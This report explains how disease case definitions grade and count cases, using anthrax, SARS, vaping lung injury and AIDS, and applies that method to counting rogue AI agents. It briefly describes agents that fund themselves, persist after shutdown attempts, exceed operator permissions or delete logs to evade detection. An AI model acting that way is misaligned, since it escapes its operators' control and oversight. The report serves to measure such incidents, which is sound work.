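# Suspected, Probable and Confirmed: Case Definitions for Rogue AI Agents

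## How disease case definitions sort suspected, probable and confirmed cases

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding whether a report of a disease counts as a case. Public health agencies use case definitions for surveillance, the routine collection of figures on who falls ill, where and when. Most definitions also grade cases by certainty, as suspected, probable or confirmed, so that an agency can start counting cases while the evidence is weak and still show which cases have good evidence.

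Reports of artificial intelligence (AI) agents that run without anyone's authority pose a similar problem. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, taking actions such as browsing websites, running code or sending messages. One report of a runaway agent may be based on server logs and another on a stranger's hunch about a social media account. The total number of such reports cannot be compared with last year's, or with another country's, unless the people counting agreed beforehand on what to count. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem.

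The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) notes that its case definitions exist so that officials can classify and count cases consistently across jurisdictions, and that health care providers should not use them to diagnose patients or decide on care. A doctor who fears a patient has anthrax will start treatment whether or not the patient fits any tier. The health department may classify the same patient much later, when the laboratory results are in, and its decision changes the case count but not the patient's care.

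### Finding reports and grading them

Epidemiologists first find reports of possible cases, which they call case ascertainment. Case classification then determines whether each report counts as a case, and in which tier. In the United States, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) writes the national definitions in documents called position statements, and each state and territory has one vote on them. CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020) lists the ascertainment criteria and the classification definition as separate parts of every statement that standardises surveillance of a disease.

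Anthrax reporting is deliberately broad at the ascertainment stage. According to CDC's *Anthrax Case Definition, Reporting, and Surveillance*, health care providers, hospitals and laboratories must report cases to their local health department, and anyone who finds an organism they suspect is *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that historically caused the disease, should contact the department immediately. Many of these suspicions could prove wrong without distorting the statistics, because cases are classified later.

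The distinction between case definition and ascertainment matters most when interpreting a trend. If hospitals order twice as many tests this year, more reports reach the health department, and the count can rise even though the disease has not spread and the definition has not changed. A change in the definition can also raise the count while ascertainment stays constant. An analyst needs to know whether either has changed to interpret a rise in cases.

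### Three kinds of criteria and the EU's general rules

The fullest short explanation of how the tiers work is in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/945* (2018), which covers more than fifty diseases. The Commission based that decision on the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1082/2013/EU* (2013), which a new regulation repealed and which ceased to be valid on 25 December 2022. The case definitions appear to remain in effect, because the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control cites the 2018 decision as their source in *EU case definitions* (2018), though that page was last updated in July 2018.

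The Commission's rules distinguish three kinds of criteria. Clinical criteria are the common signs and symptoms that together give a general picture of the disease. Laboratory criteria list test methods, and one positive result is usually enough to confirm a case. Patients meet the epidemiological criteria if they have an epidemiological link through exposure, such as contact with a person or animal with a laboratory-confirmed infection, a source of infection shared with a confirmed case, contaminated food, water or environment, or work in a laboratory where exposure could occur. At least one case in the chain of transmission must be laboratory-confirmed, but investigators need not reconstruct the whole chain in outbreaks that spread through the air or by the faecal-oral route.

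Case definitions combine these criteria into three tiers. The lowest, called "possible" in EU law and "suspect" or "suspected" in American definitions, usually covers people who meet the clinical criteria but have no laboratory or epidemiological evidence. A probable case usually meets the clinical criteria and has an epidemiological link. A confirmed case has a positive laboratory result, with or without symptoms.

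The Commission also describes the possible tier as having high sensitivity and low specificity, which means that it includes most people who have the disease along with some who do not. It describes the confirmed tier as highly specific and less sensitive, so most of the cases in it are true, but it misses some. The rules do not describe the probable tier this way, which is understandable because the strength of an epidemiological link varies so much. For example, handling the hide of an animal with proven anthrax is far better evidence than having eaten at the same restaurant as a patient.

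Some diseases depart from the general pattern. For chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral infection, the Commission requires laboratory evidence of one kind of antibody in a single blood sample even for a probable case. For anthrax, it has no "possible" tier. The clinical criteria for intestinal anthrax are fever with severe abdominal pain or diarrhoea, so a tier based on symptoms alone would include many ordinary stomach infections. A confirmed case of anthrax must meet the clinical criteria and have a laboratory result, although countries whose systems do not record symptoms should report every laboratory-confirmed person as a confirmed case. A positive nasal swab from someone without symptoms does not count towards confirmation.

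A case can also be classed as suspected because of a laboratory result. The 2011 US case definition for babesiosis, a tick-borne infection of the red blood cells, is reproduced in CDC's *2012 Nationally Notifiable Diseases and Conditions and Current Case Definitions* (2012). It reserved the suspected tier for positive test results that came with too little information about the patient. The lowest tier may therefore hold either symptoms without a test or a test result without a patient history, depending on which kind of report tends to arrive alone.

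### Anthrax in the current US definition

The United States has used its current anthrax definition since 2025. Lin (2025) explained in *2025 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* that the revision extended the laboratory criteria to every species of *Bacillus* that produces anthrax toxin. It also added the signs of welder's anthrax, a rare and severe pneumonia in metalworkers.

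A patient can meet CDC's clinical criteria for anthrax in several ways. A death of unknown cause qualifies if the affected organs are consistent with anthrax. Any other patient must have an illness with no more likely explanation, plus either one specific sign or two nonspecific ones. The specific signs are fluid around the lungs, a widened space between the lungs on a scan, blood in the cerebrospinal fluid, a characteristic skin lesion, and pneumonia. The list of 22 nonspecific signs includes fever, cough, headache and nausea.

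CDC divides laboratory evidence of anthrax by strength. Confirmatory evidence includes anthrax bacteria cultured from the patient and identified by the Laboratory Response Network, a US system of specialised laboratories. It also includes a fourfold rise in antibodies between two blood samples taken weeks apart from an unvaccinated person. Presumptive evidence, which is weaker, includes bacteria with the right shape and staining under the microscope, or a positive result on an established test in a certified laboratory. An epidemiological link requires exposure to something that investigators suspect or know to be contaminated, or the same exposure as another person with laboratory-confirmed anthrax. CDC also uses vital records, a fourth source of evidence that the EU's general rules do not include. This evidence is a death certificate that lists anthrax as a cause of death or a significant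 contributing condition.

The tiers follow from these parts:

- A suspect case has the death certificate and nothing else.
- A probable case has the clinical picture with either presumptive laboratory evidence or an epidemiological link, or else a death certificate with presumptive laboratory evidence.
- A confirmed case has confirmatory laboratory evidence together with either the clinical picture or a death certificate.

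The tiers grade how sure the health department is that a person had anthrax, not how ill that person was. Everyone in the suspect tier is dead, while a patient with a treated skin lesion and a positive culture is a confirmed case.

*Welder's Anthrax Treated with Obiltoxaximab* describes a welding apprentice in Louisiana who fell ill in September 2024, the ninth documented case of welder's anthrax. Doctors drained fluid from around his lungs, and he survived. The fluid alone would meet the clinical criteria if no other cause were more likely, but he would not be counted in any tier, because the current definition has no place for a living patient with symptoms and no other evidence. A link to a contaminated workplace would make him a probable case, and a positive culture would make him a confirmed one. Under the 2010 definition, a patient with symptoms alone was a suspected case, a label that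 has barely changed in fifteen years but now covers a completely different group of people.

Health departments may move a case between tiers as results come in, and CDC wants to be told of such changes by the next business day for the most urgent anthrax cases. Totals in CDC's weekly national tables can reflect different standards of certainty because the tiers counted vary by disease. The anthrax total combines confirmed and probable cases and leaves out suspect cases, according to Lin, while the rubella total has included only confirmed cases since 2025.

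The definition also specifies when the same person can be counted again. Someone already counted becomes a new case only after completing treatment, meeting the confirmatory laboratory criteria again and having a new exposure. Without such a rule, a patient who tests positive at two hospitals could be recorded as two cases.

Jurisdictions draw the lines between these categories differently. A person with a compatible illness who has handled an animal with confirmed anthrax is a probable case in the EU and the United States. Under the Government of Canada's *National case definition* (2008), the same person is a suspect case, and becomes a probable case if a laboratory detects the bacterium's DNA. In the EU, that DNA result would confirm the case. Comparing probable cases in Canada and the EU therefore means comparing different groups of patients.

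### Writing criteria so that software can apply them

Prose definitions can be misread, especially when they contain many "and"s and "or"s. CSTE therefore supplements each definition with tables that software can process. CSTE's *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation* explains the three letters used in the tables. S marks a criterion that is sufficient alone. N marks a necessary criterion, and every N in a column must hold. O stands for "one or more", and at least one O criterion from each category in the column, such as clinical or laboratory, must hold together with all the N criteria. Each column is a complete set of conditions for a tier, and if a tier has more than one column, a case needs to satisfy only one of them.

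The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Case Classification Table* (2018) applies the notation to an older version of the anthrax definition. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Criterion | Suspect | Probable, by test | Probable, by exposure | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained death | N | N | N | N |
| Organ damage typical of the disease | N | N | N | N |
| Anthrax test requested | N | | | |
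| No known association with another case | N | | | |
| Typical bacteria under the microscope | | O | | |
| Positive result on an established test | | O | | |
| Same exposure as a laboratory-confirmed patient | | | O | |
| Same food as a laboratory-confirmed patient | | | O | |
| Exposure to contaminated material | | | O | |
| Culture identified by a specialised laboratory | | | | O |
| Toxin component detected in blood serum | | | | O |

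Take a person who died of an unknown cause, with organ damage typical of anthrax and a positive result on an established test. Both N criteria in the "probable, by test" column hold, and so does one of its O criteria, so the software returns "probable". It does not need to know anything about exposure. If a culture later comes back positive, the confirmed column holds as well and the case moves up. As a logical formula, a column with one category of O criteria reads:

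(N₁ and N₂ and …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

An N can also require that something be absent, as in the row about association with other cases. Whoever fills in the table has to decide whether each criterion matters for each tier, leaving the cell empty if it doesn't, and cannot rely on a vague phrase like "credible evidence". CSTE uses the same letters in separate ascertainment tables, which set out which patients to report.

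### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three quantities describe how well a definition performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the definition counts. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves out. Positive predictive value is the share of counted cases that are true cases, and it matters most to a reader of the published figure.

Suppose people send in 10,000 sightings of rogue AI agents, where a sighting is any unclassified report or trace that may come from one. Suppose also that 10 of the sightings are real, and that the case definition has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. (These numbers are invented.) The definition would count 9 of the 10 real sightings, and would wrongly count 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100.

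| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Left out | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the 109 counted cases only 9 are real, about 8%. Where *p* is the share of real cases among all sightings, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

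With *p* at one in a thousand, false alarms far outnumber true cases even though the definition is right about 99% of the time. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because catching all 10 true cases would raise the predictive value only to about 9%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would lift the predictive value to about 47%, because false alarms would fall from about 100 to about 10.

The apparent trend is also misleading. If sightings double to 20,000 the following year, perhaps after a famous incident, while real cases stay at 10, the number of cases meeting the definition almost doubles, from about 109 to 209.

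Tiers help with this. An epidemiological link raises *p*. If investigators look only at 100 sightings with a link to a known case, and 10 of these are real, the same definition yields 9 true cases and about one false one, for a predictive value of roughly 91%. A confirmatory test adds specificity. If the 109 counted cases go through a further test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, about 7 true cases and one false case remain. The predictive value is then close to 88%, but 3 of the 10 real cases are missed. This calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of those in the original criteria. If the same thing causes errors in both, such as a person who is good at imitating an AI agent, the gain shrinks or disappears.

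These figures cover only sightings that were reported to the people counting. If another 10 real cases went unnoticed, the surveillance system as a whole has caught 9 of 20, and refining the definition would not reveal the missed cases.

### Terms for AI agents

Applying case definitions to AI agents requires defining the "disease". Every agent starts out with an operator, the person or organisation that directs it or is entitled to stop it. In the rest of this report, a rogue AI agent is one that keeps itself running with no operator directing it or able to stop it.

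Unauthorised agent activity is a lesser category, in which an agent acts beyond what its operator allowed but still runs on resources the operator controls. An example is a coding agent that runs on its company's own servers and opens a network connection the company had forbidden. The consequences may be serious, but the company can switch the machine off. Look-alikes are reports that resemble a case but are not one, such as a social media account that claims to be a free AI but is run by a person.

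Three features could serve as evidence that an agent has gone rogue.

**Autonomy** means the agent chooses its own actions over many steps without a person directing them. An agent that plans and carries out a week of work from one instruction has a lot of autonomy, while a chatbot that answers single questions has very little.

**Self-funding** means that the agent earns or steals the money or computing power it runs on. An agent that pays for a server out of its own income would qualify, as would one that runs on a hijacked computer.

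**Persistence** means that the agent keeps running, or restores itself, after attempts to stop it or the loss of the machine on which it started. A program that its owner forgot to switch off does not show persistence, however long it has been running.

Autonomy, self-funding and persistence are the proposed counterparts of the clinical, epidemiological and laboratory criteria, but they match imperfectly. The three disease criteria are all evidence of one fact, that a particular microbe has infected a particular person. The three agent features are closer to separate facts, so a full set of criteria would have to specify what evidence of each is enough for each tier. No single feature identifies a rogue agent, since many authorised agents are autonomous and ordinary malware has long survived attempts to remove it.

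Agent cases also have no obvious equivalent of the culture. A laboratory can grow *Bacillus anthracis* from a specimen whatever the patient or the doctor believes, whereas the best evidence about an agent may be logs held by the company that built it. Agent cases are also harder to count. Because each patient is one person, the anthrax definition needs only a short rule to prevent double counting. But an agent can run as hundreds of copies at once, and no one has yet chosen a rule for whether these make one case or hundreds.

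## SARS and vaping lung injury: grading cases without a confirmatory test

Epidemiologists sometimes have to count cases of a new illness before any laboratory can confirm one. People counting rogue AI agents also lack an accepted test. Two outbreaks show how case tiers work without one. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a viral pneumonia, spread from southern China to other countries in 2003, and health agencies had been counting cases for weeks before scientists agreed on which virus caused it. In August 2019, CDC began tracking a lung injury among Americans who vaped. CDC's definition of that injury had a "confirmed" tier although no test for its cause existed.

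### WHO's criteria for SARS

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and published its first case definition three days later. The SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology*, part of a review for the Hong Kong government, reproduces the successive versions. Under the version of 1 April, a suspect case was a person who had sought care after 1 November 2002 and had all of the following:

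- a fever above 38°C
- a cough or difficulty breathing
- in the ten days before symptoms began, close contact with a suspect or probable case, or travel to or residence in an affected area

WHO classified SARS cases as suspect or probable and had no confirmed tier. A suspect case became probable if a chest X-ray showed pneumonia or respiratory distress syndrome (a severe form of lung failure), or if an autopsy found signs of that syndrome without an identifiable cause.

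Many illnesses cause fever and a cough, so the case definition relied heavily on exposure to separate SARS from everything else. Close contact meant caring for a patient, living with one, or touching a patient's body fluids or respiratory secretions (Lingappa, McDonald and colleagues, 2004, *Wresting SARS from Uncertainty*). But the patient only had to be a suspect case. In April 2003 WHO could not require a laboratory-confirmed case in the chain of transmission, as the EU's rules do. One person wrongly classed as a suspect case could therefore lead to a feverish relative being wrongly classed as one too. The United States later dealt with this by excluding anyone whose only exposure was to a person it had since excluded.

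Travel was a looser link, because it depended on an official list of places, which CDC kept for the United States. When CDC added the whole of mainland China, officials started counting travellers from provinces other than Guangdong within hours, and mainland China soon became the most common travel exposure (Schrag, Brooks and colleagues, *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003*, 2004). Once CDC had lifted its last travel alert and ten more days had passed, a returning traveller with a fever and a cough no longer met the definition, so CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) told readers to expect no more suspect or probable cases after July.

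WHO called SARS a "diagnosis of exclusion", meaning that doctors arrive at it by ruling out other explanations. Its April rules covered what to do as more information came in:

- If another diagnosis fully explained the illness, officials discarded the case.
- If a suspect patient recovered but nothing else fully explained the illness, the case stayed suspect.
- If a suspect patient died and nobody performed an autopsy, the case stayed suspect, unless investigators placed it in a chain of transmission, which made it probable.
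- If an autopsy found no sign of respiratory distress syndrome, officials discarded the case.

"Fully explained" leaves room for judgement. In Vietnam, investigators accepted proven tuberculosis, or improvement within 48 hours of starting antibacterial drugs, as a full explanation, according to *Clinical Description of a Completed Outbreak of SARS in Vietnam, February–May, 2003*. Blood tests later found antibodies to the virus in 61 of the 62 patients still counted as cases, so almost all were true cases. Nobody knows how many suspected patients the investigators had excluded, or whether any of those had SARS.

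### What changed when laboratory tests arrived

By 16 April scientists had agreed that a new coronavirus caused SARS, but the first tests for it were poor at ruling the disease out. One antibody test became reliable only about 20 days after symptoms began, and another after about 10. Polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects the virus's genetic material, worked earlier but missed many infected people. *Diagnostic Criteria during SARS Outbreak in Hong Kong* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2004) put the sensitivity of a first PCR test on nose and throat samples at roughly 60 to 70%.

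Under WHO's revision of 1 May, a positive test made a suspect case probable, even without an X-ray. WHO told doctors not to downgrade patients because of a negative test or while waiting for results.

A negative antibody test late in the illness was stronger evidence against SARS than a negative first PCR test. Out of 100 infected patients, a first PCR test would have missed 30 to 40. An antibody test on blood taken weeks into the illness would have missed fewer than five, because nearly all patients have detectable antibodies by then. In June, CSTE changed the US definition so that a negative result on such a late sample was enough to exclude a case. CDC also moved the earliest date for the sample from 21 to 28 days after symptoms began because some patients had produced antibodies later than expected.

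The same question applies when a company searches its logs for a rogue agent and finds nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the search would have found an agent that was there. If the agent could have deleted the logs or avoided being logged, the result is closer to a negative early PCR test than to a negative late antibody test.

The US tiers had a separate problem because they were based on severity rather than certainty. From 29 April, CDC classed severe illness with the right exposure as probable and moderate illness as suspect, whether the laboratory result was positive or negative. A patient with proven infection but no pneumonia would have been a suspect case in the United States and a probable case under WHO's May definition. All eight Americans with confirmed infections had pneumonia, so this never happened. But people can easily mistake a tier based on severity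 for one based on certainty when the sickest patients are also the most likely to have the disease.

### Recounts in the United States and Taiwan

Both places cut their totals by about half once they had antibody results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States, suspect cases | 344 | 175 |
| United States, probable cases | 74 | 36 |
| Taiwan, cases | 665 | 346 |
| Taiwan, deaths | 180 | 37 |

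The US count of SARS cases fell from 418 to 211 in July 2003. *CDC cuts US SARS case count in half* (2003), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, attributed the drop to a change in the case definition. Only eight of the remaining 211 cases had a positive antibody test. The other 203 people had not given a late blood sample, and CDC kept them in the count without knowing whether they had had SARS.

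Kapp (2003), in *WHO lowers figures on SARS infections*, reported that Taiwan announced its revision in October, after laboratories had run new antibody tests on stored samples. (Sources differ slightly on the earlier total, which the broadcaster VOA gave as 682.) A WHO spokesman told VOA that many of the patients might have had other viral pneumonias. The revision also lowered the share of Taiwan's cases that ended in death from 27% to 11%.

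However, some of the cases Taiwan removed had never been adequately tested. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) notes that Taiwan had discarded 325 cases since 11 July, and that laboratory information was insufficient or incomplete for 135 of them. Of those 135 people, 101 had died, and many may not have lived long enough to produce antibodies. In Hong Kong, for example, Chan and colleagues excluded 63 patients from their analysis because they had died before day 21. If all 101 deaths were included in Taiwan's earlier toll of 180, they account for most of the fall to 37.

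The United States and Taiwan therefore treated untested patients in opposite ways. Taiwan's total would have been 481 if it had kept its 135, and the US total would have been eight if it had dropped everyone without a positive test. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but comparing the two totals is misleading unless the reader knows which rule each place followed.

Some sightings of AI agents will remain untestable too, for instance when a hosting company has wiped the server. The criteria should specify in advance whether to keep such sightings, drop them or list them separately. A separate list seems best, since readers can then include or exclude them.

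Revisions to the SARS counts continued after the outbreak ended. WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that all known person-to-person transmission had stopped. The reported worldwide death toll was 813 on 11 July, later reached 916, and fell to 774 after Taiwan revised its figures. WHO's final table lists 8,096 cases, including 27 probable cases in the United States, of which apparently only eight had laboratory confirmation.

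### How well the SARS criteria performed

Researchers also used late antibody tests to check how many patients who met the clinical criteria had SARS. Schrag and colleagues reviewed 1,460 US reports of unexplained respiratory illness, of which 398 met the US criteria for a suspect or probable case. Definitive laboratory results were available for 214 of the 398. Chan and colleagues did a similar check on 375 patients with probable SARS in five Hong Kong hospitals. The share of true cases differed greatly between the two studies.

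| Patients with definitive results | Number | Had SARS | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, suspect and probable | 214 | 8 | 4% |
| US, probable only | 47 | 8 | 17% |
| Hong Kong, probable | 375 | 353 | 94% |
| Hong Kong, probable with close contact | 329 | 322 | 98% |
| Hong Kong, probable with possible contact only | 46 | 31 | 67% |

"Possible contact" meant living in a building with a cluster of cases, or staying or working in a hospital compound with one. The researchers needed this category because all of Hong Kong was an affected area. Every resident met WHO's exposure criterion, so the criterion could not help distinguish one patient with pneumonia from another.

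About one in six probable SARS cases in the United States were true cases, compared with 94% in Hong Kong, even though both studies used versions of CDC's criteria. Most of the gap could come from how common SARS was among the patients. In the US data, the probable tier included all eight infected patients and 39 of the 206 uninfected ones, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 81%. If three quarters of the US patients had been infected instead of 4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a predictive value of 94%, matching Hong Kong's. This comparison is rough because the US sensitivity is based on eight people. A Hong Kong screening clinic, where doctors saw patients before admission, fell in between, with an estimated predictive value of 54%.

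A predictive value measured where a disease is common is of little use where the disease is rare. Australia, which had six probable SARS cases in all, adjusted its criteria for this reason. It excluded people whose only exposure was less than eight hours in transit at an airport in an affected area, and suspect cases whose illness was mild and cleared up on its own.

The 100% sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks. Schrag and colleagues could calculate it only among people who already met the suspect or probable criteria, because nobody else had the confirmatory tests. Local health departments had ruled out many other patients without reporting them to CDC, and the calculation leaves out any true cases among them.

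### How thorough was the search for other causes?

If SARS was a diagnosis of exclusion, the case count depended on how thoroughly doctors looked for other causes. Early in the outbreak this varied by place, because local clinicians decided which tests to order and how to interpret them. After the outbreak, CDC finished testing samples from 201 suspect and probable patients for about a dozen other infections, including influenza and several kinds of bacterial pneumonia. Of these patients, 95 (47%) had evidence of at least one of those infections.

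The search found another infection in only 45% of the patients who turned out not to have SARS, even though something else must have made them ill. A test of exclusion that used the full set of laboratory methods would have failed to rule out more than half of them. An unexplained illness was therefore weak evidence of SARS in a country where hardly anyone had it.

Excluding patients who had another diagnosis could also discard true cases. CDC had suitable samples from only two of the eight confirmed SARS patients, and one of the two also showed a rise in antibodies to influenza B. If that result had come back before the SARS test, a doctor might have attributed the illness to influenza alone and ruled out SARS. Schrag and colleagues advised accepting an alternative diagnosis only after weighing the strength of the patient's exposure to SARS, the specificity of the other test, and whether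 the symptoms and course of the illness fitted that diagnosis.

In Hong Kong, the 22 patients without antibodies mostly had ordinary illnesses. Fifteen recovered on antibiotics, two died of bacterial pneumonia, and five died of existing conditions such as cancer or heart failure. Doctors could recognise several of these explanations only after seeing how the patient responded to treatment.

### Vaping lung injury and confirmation by exclusion

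The injury that CDC named EVALI (e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury) was harder to identify than SARS because investigators did not know which substance to test for. CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019), dated 18 September, sets out two tiers of cases.

| Criterion | Confirmed | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Vaping or "dabbing" in the 90 days before symptoms | Required | Required |
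| Abnormal patches in the lungs on an X-ray or CT scan | Required | Required |
| Tests for lung infection | Minimum set done, all negative | Infection found, or minimum set not done |
| Doctors' judgement that infection is not the sole cause | Not needed | Required |
| No other plausible diagnosis in the medical record | Required | Required |

Dabbing here means inhaling vapour from a heated substance, such as a cannabis concentrate. The minimum tests were a respiratory virus panel and, if local conditions justified it, an influenza test. Any other infection test the patient's condition called for also had to be negative. Other plausible diagnoses included heart disease, rheumatic disease and cancer. For deaths outside hospital, CDC used a separate definition based on pathological evidence and added those cases to the same total.

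A confirmed EVALI case had a history of vaping, lung damage and a series of negative test results. It ranked above a probable case because doctors had searched more thoroughly for infection. "Confirmed" therefore did not mean, as it does for anthrax, that a laboratory had found the cause.

CDC also placed the burden of proof differently from WHO. Under WHO's rules, a SARS case still counted until somebody found another explanation, so a patient never tested for influenza could remain a probable case. For EVALI, a case could not be confirmed unless the patient had received a minimum set of tests for infection. The last criterion in the table is weaker, since a medical record may contain no evidence of cancer because nobody looked for it. If confirming a rogue AI agent depends on ruling out other explanations, including a human operator, the criteria should name the checks that investigators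 must complete, as CDC did for infections.

Between August 2019 and January 2020, CDC received reports of 2,668 hospitalized EVALI patients. Of these, 1,401 (53%) were confirmed cases and 1,267 (47%) were probable. A patient could be classed as probable simply because a test had not been done, so the near-even split does not mean that doctors doubted half the diagnoses.

Data from Illinois suggest that requiring negative infection tests affected which patients were classified as confirmed cases. Of 104 patients who reported using products containing THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, 46 were confirmed cases, compared with two of 17 who reported using only nicotine products. None of the nine patients with no indication of any THC use was confirmed. Most of the nine lacked the minimum negative tests, in some instances because their doctors had not considered infection.

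Among these Illinois patients, 96% of confirmed cases reported using THC, compared with 86% of confirmed and probable cases together. The higher figure may be closer to the truth if the probable tier contained more people with ordinary infections, or it may partly reflect which patients had which tests. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The sensitivity and predictive value of the EVALI tiers are also hard to calculate, because that requires an independent test for comparison, such as the late antibody tests for SARS.

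### How investigators found the suspected cause

Even an imperfect definition gave investigators a group of patients to compare. Interviews pointed towards THC. Of the 2,022 hospital patients whose products CDC knew about, 82% had used products containing it. In October 2019 investigators still had not identified a specific chemical as the cause or ruled out nicotine products.

Laboratories next tested fluid that doctors had washed out of patients' lungs. In November, CDC announced that they had found vitamin E acetate and had not detected the other chemicals of concern on their list. CDC called this direct evidence of the chemical at the main site of the injury. The result narrowed the search from any vaped product to one ingredient, though finding a substance in damaged lungs does not by itself prove that it caused the damage. NZ Doctor's *Outbreak of lung injury* (2019), which reprinted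 CDC's statement, gives the count at that point as 2,051 cases and 39 confirmed deaths.

Every EVALI patient had vaped or dabbed, because the case definition required it, so the case count alone, even at 2,000, was no evidence that vaping had caused the injury. Investigators had to look at things the definition left open, such as which products people used and what was in their lungs. The same limit would apply to counts of rogue AI agents. If the criteria required traces of one company's model, that model would appear in every case, and the count could not show whether there were also rogue agents built on other models.

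## AIDS, COVID-19 and Lyme disease: how changed definitions moved the counts

The SARS recounts came at the end of the outbreak or later, when officials could review a closed list of patients. Health agencies often change a case definition while new cases are still arriving, as they did for AIDS in 1993, COVID-19 in 2020 and Lyme disease in 2022. The count may then change because of the new criteria, because the disease is spreading or receding, or both. After each of these three changes, newly reported cases rose by more than two thirds, and analysts had to work out how much of the rise reflected an actual increase in disease.

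### What goes into a count

Let T be the number of true cases among the reports found, L the number of look-alikes, Se the definition's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The count, C, is the sum of the true cases that the definition counts and the look-alikes that it wrongly lets in:

C = T × Se + L × (1 − Sp)

If N true cases occur and the search finds a share *a* of them, then T = N × *a*. Most people reading a trend want to know about N, but any of the other quantities can change the count. The numbers below are invented.

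| What changed | T | L | Se | Sp | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting year) | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 95% | 130 |
| Twice as many true cases found | 200 | 1,000 | 80% | 95% | 210 |
| Twice as many look-alikes found | 100 | 2,000 | 80% | 95% | 180 |
| Definition catches more true cases | 100 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 145 |
| Definition lets in more look-alikes | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 180 |

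A rise from 130 to 180 could come from more look-alikes or from looser criteria, and the total alone cannot show which. The total can also understate real growth. In the second row, true cases double but the count rises by only 62%, because the number of look-alikes stays at 50.

A new definition changes Se and Sp, while a change in ascertainment changes T and L. *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease, Connecticut, 1996–2007* compares four methods the state used to find cases, and attributes most of the large swings in the state's figures to switches between them. Physicians' own reports also yielded 16% more cases a year when laboratories had to report positive tests, possibly because officials' follow-up calls reminded physicians to report.

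### AIDS in the United States, 1993

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys immune cells called CD4 T-lymphocytes. Before 1993, US surveillance of AIDS relied mainly on certain illnesses, such as opportunistic infections, that take hold when the immune system fails. On 1 January 1993 CDC added four further grounds for counting someone with HIV as an AIDS case:

- fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, or a CD4 share below 14% of all lymphocytes
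- tuberculosis of the lungs
- recurrent pneumonia
- invasive cervical cancer

CDC expanded its AIDS case definition to show more accurately how many people had severe immune damage and to make reporting simpler. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition* shows that the count more than doubled among people aged 13 and over.

| Basis of the report | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
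| Older criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| Added criteria only | none | 55,432 | |
| Total | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |

A low CD4 count alone accounted for 91% of the cases that qualified under the added criteria. Many of these people had had a low count for some time, and they all became reportable on 1 January. The quarterly total fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the fourth. Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the 1993 cases in earlier years, compared with 42% of the 1992 cases. CDC had expected a 75% rise and attributed the larger actual rise to health departments' quick adoption of the new criteria.

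CDC warned against ignoring the 55,432 and concluding that AIDS declined by 2%. Some people reported for a low CD4 count also had one of the illnesses in the old definition, but nobody needed to report it once the CD4 count had qualified them. There may also have been an error in the other direction, because health departments that followed up the CD4 reports could have found such illnesses that they would otherwise have missed.

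CDC therefore estimated what the counts would have been under the old definition. Most people with a low CD4 count would eventually develop one of the illnesses in that definition. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* used a study of people with HIV to estimate the time from a given CD4 count to the first such illness. The median was 19 months. CDC gave each person reported only for a low CD4 count an estimated date of illness, added these cases to the illnesses doctors had diagnosed, and adjusted for late reports. This produced about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3% instead of 111%.

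Even the 3% rise may be partly due to the changed definition. CDC had no data on how long people with the three added illnesses would take to develop one of the illnesses in the older definition, so it counted them. They made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 estimate. Without them, the totals would be roughly 57,600 and 57,000, a fall of 1%. Leaving them all out overcorrects, since some would have developed an older illness in the same year. The overall trend was therefore close to flat, and could have been a small rise or a small fall.

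The adjusted figures differed much more between groups. They fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men and rose by 8% among people who injected drugs and by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact. The 8% rise calls for caution, because nearly half of the people reported with an added illness were heterosexuals who injected drugs. Reported cases also rose by 24%, from 783 to 968, among children under 13, for whom CDC had not changed the criteria. Nearly all of these children had caught HIV from their mothers, so the rise offers some independent support for growth in cases among women.

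The peak year also depends on whether cases are counted by date of diagnosis or date of report. CDC's *HIV Surveillance*, a later review of the years 1981 to 2008, puts the peak in new AIDS diagnoses at 75,457 in 1992. Reports peaked in 1993, but many of them were for people diagnosed earlier.

Whether the 1993 definition was more sensitive or less specific depends on what a "true case" is. If a true case is a person with severe immune damage, the old criteria missed tens of thousands of cases and the new ones raised sensitivity. But the new criteria lowered specificity if a true case must have one of the illnesses in the old criteria, because someone with only a low CD4 count is not yet a case. An analyst has to define a true case before using the formula. Widening a count of rogue AI agents to include unauthorised activity on an operator's own servers would change that definition, and the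 new total would no longer measure the same thing.

### COVID-19 in China, early 2020

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 definition in seven weeks.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
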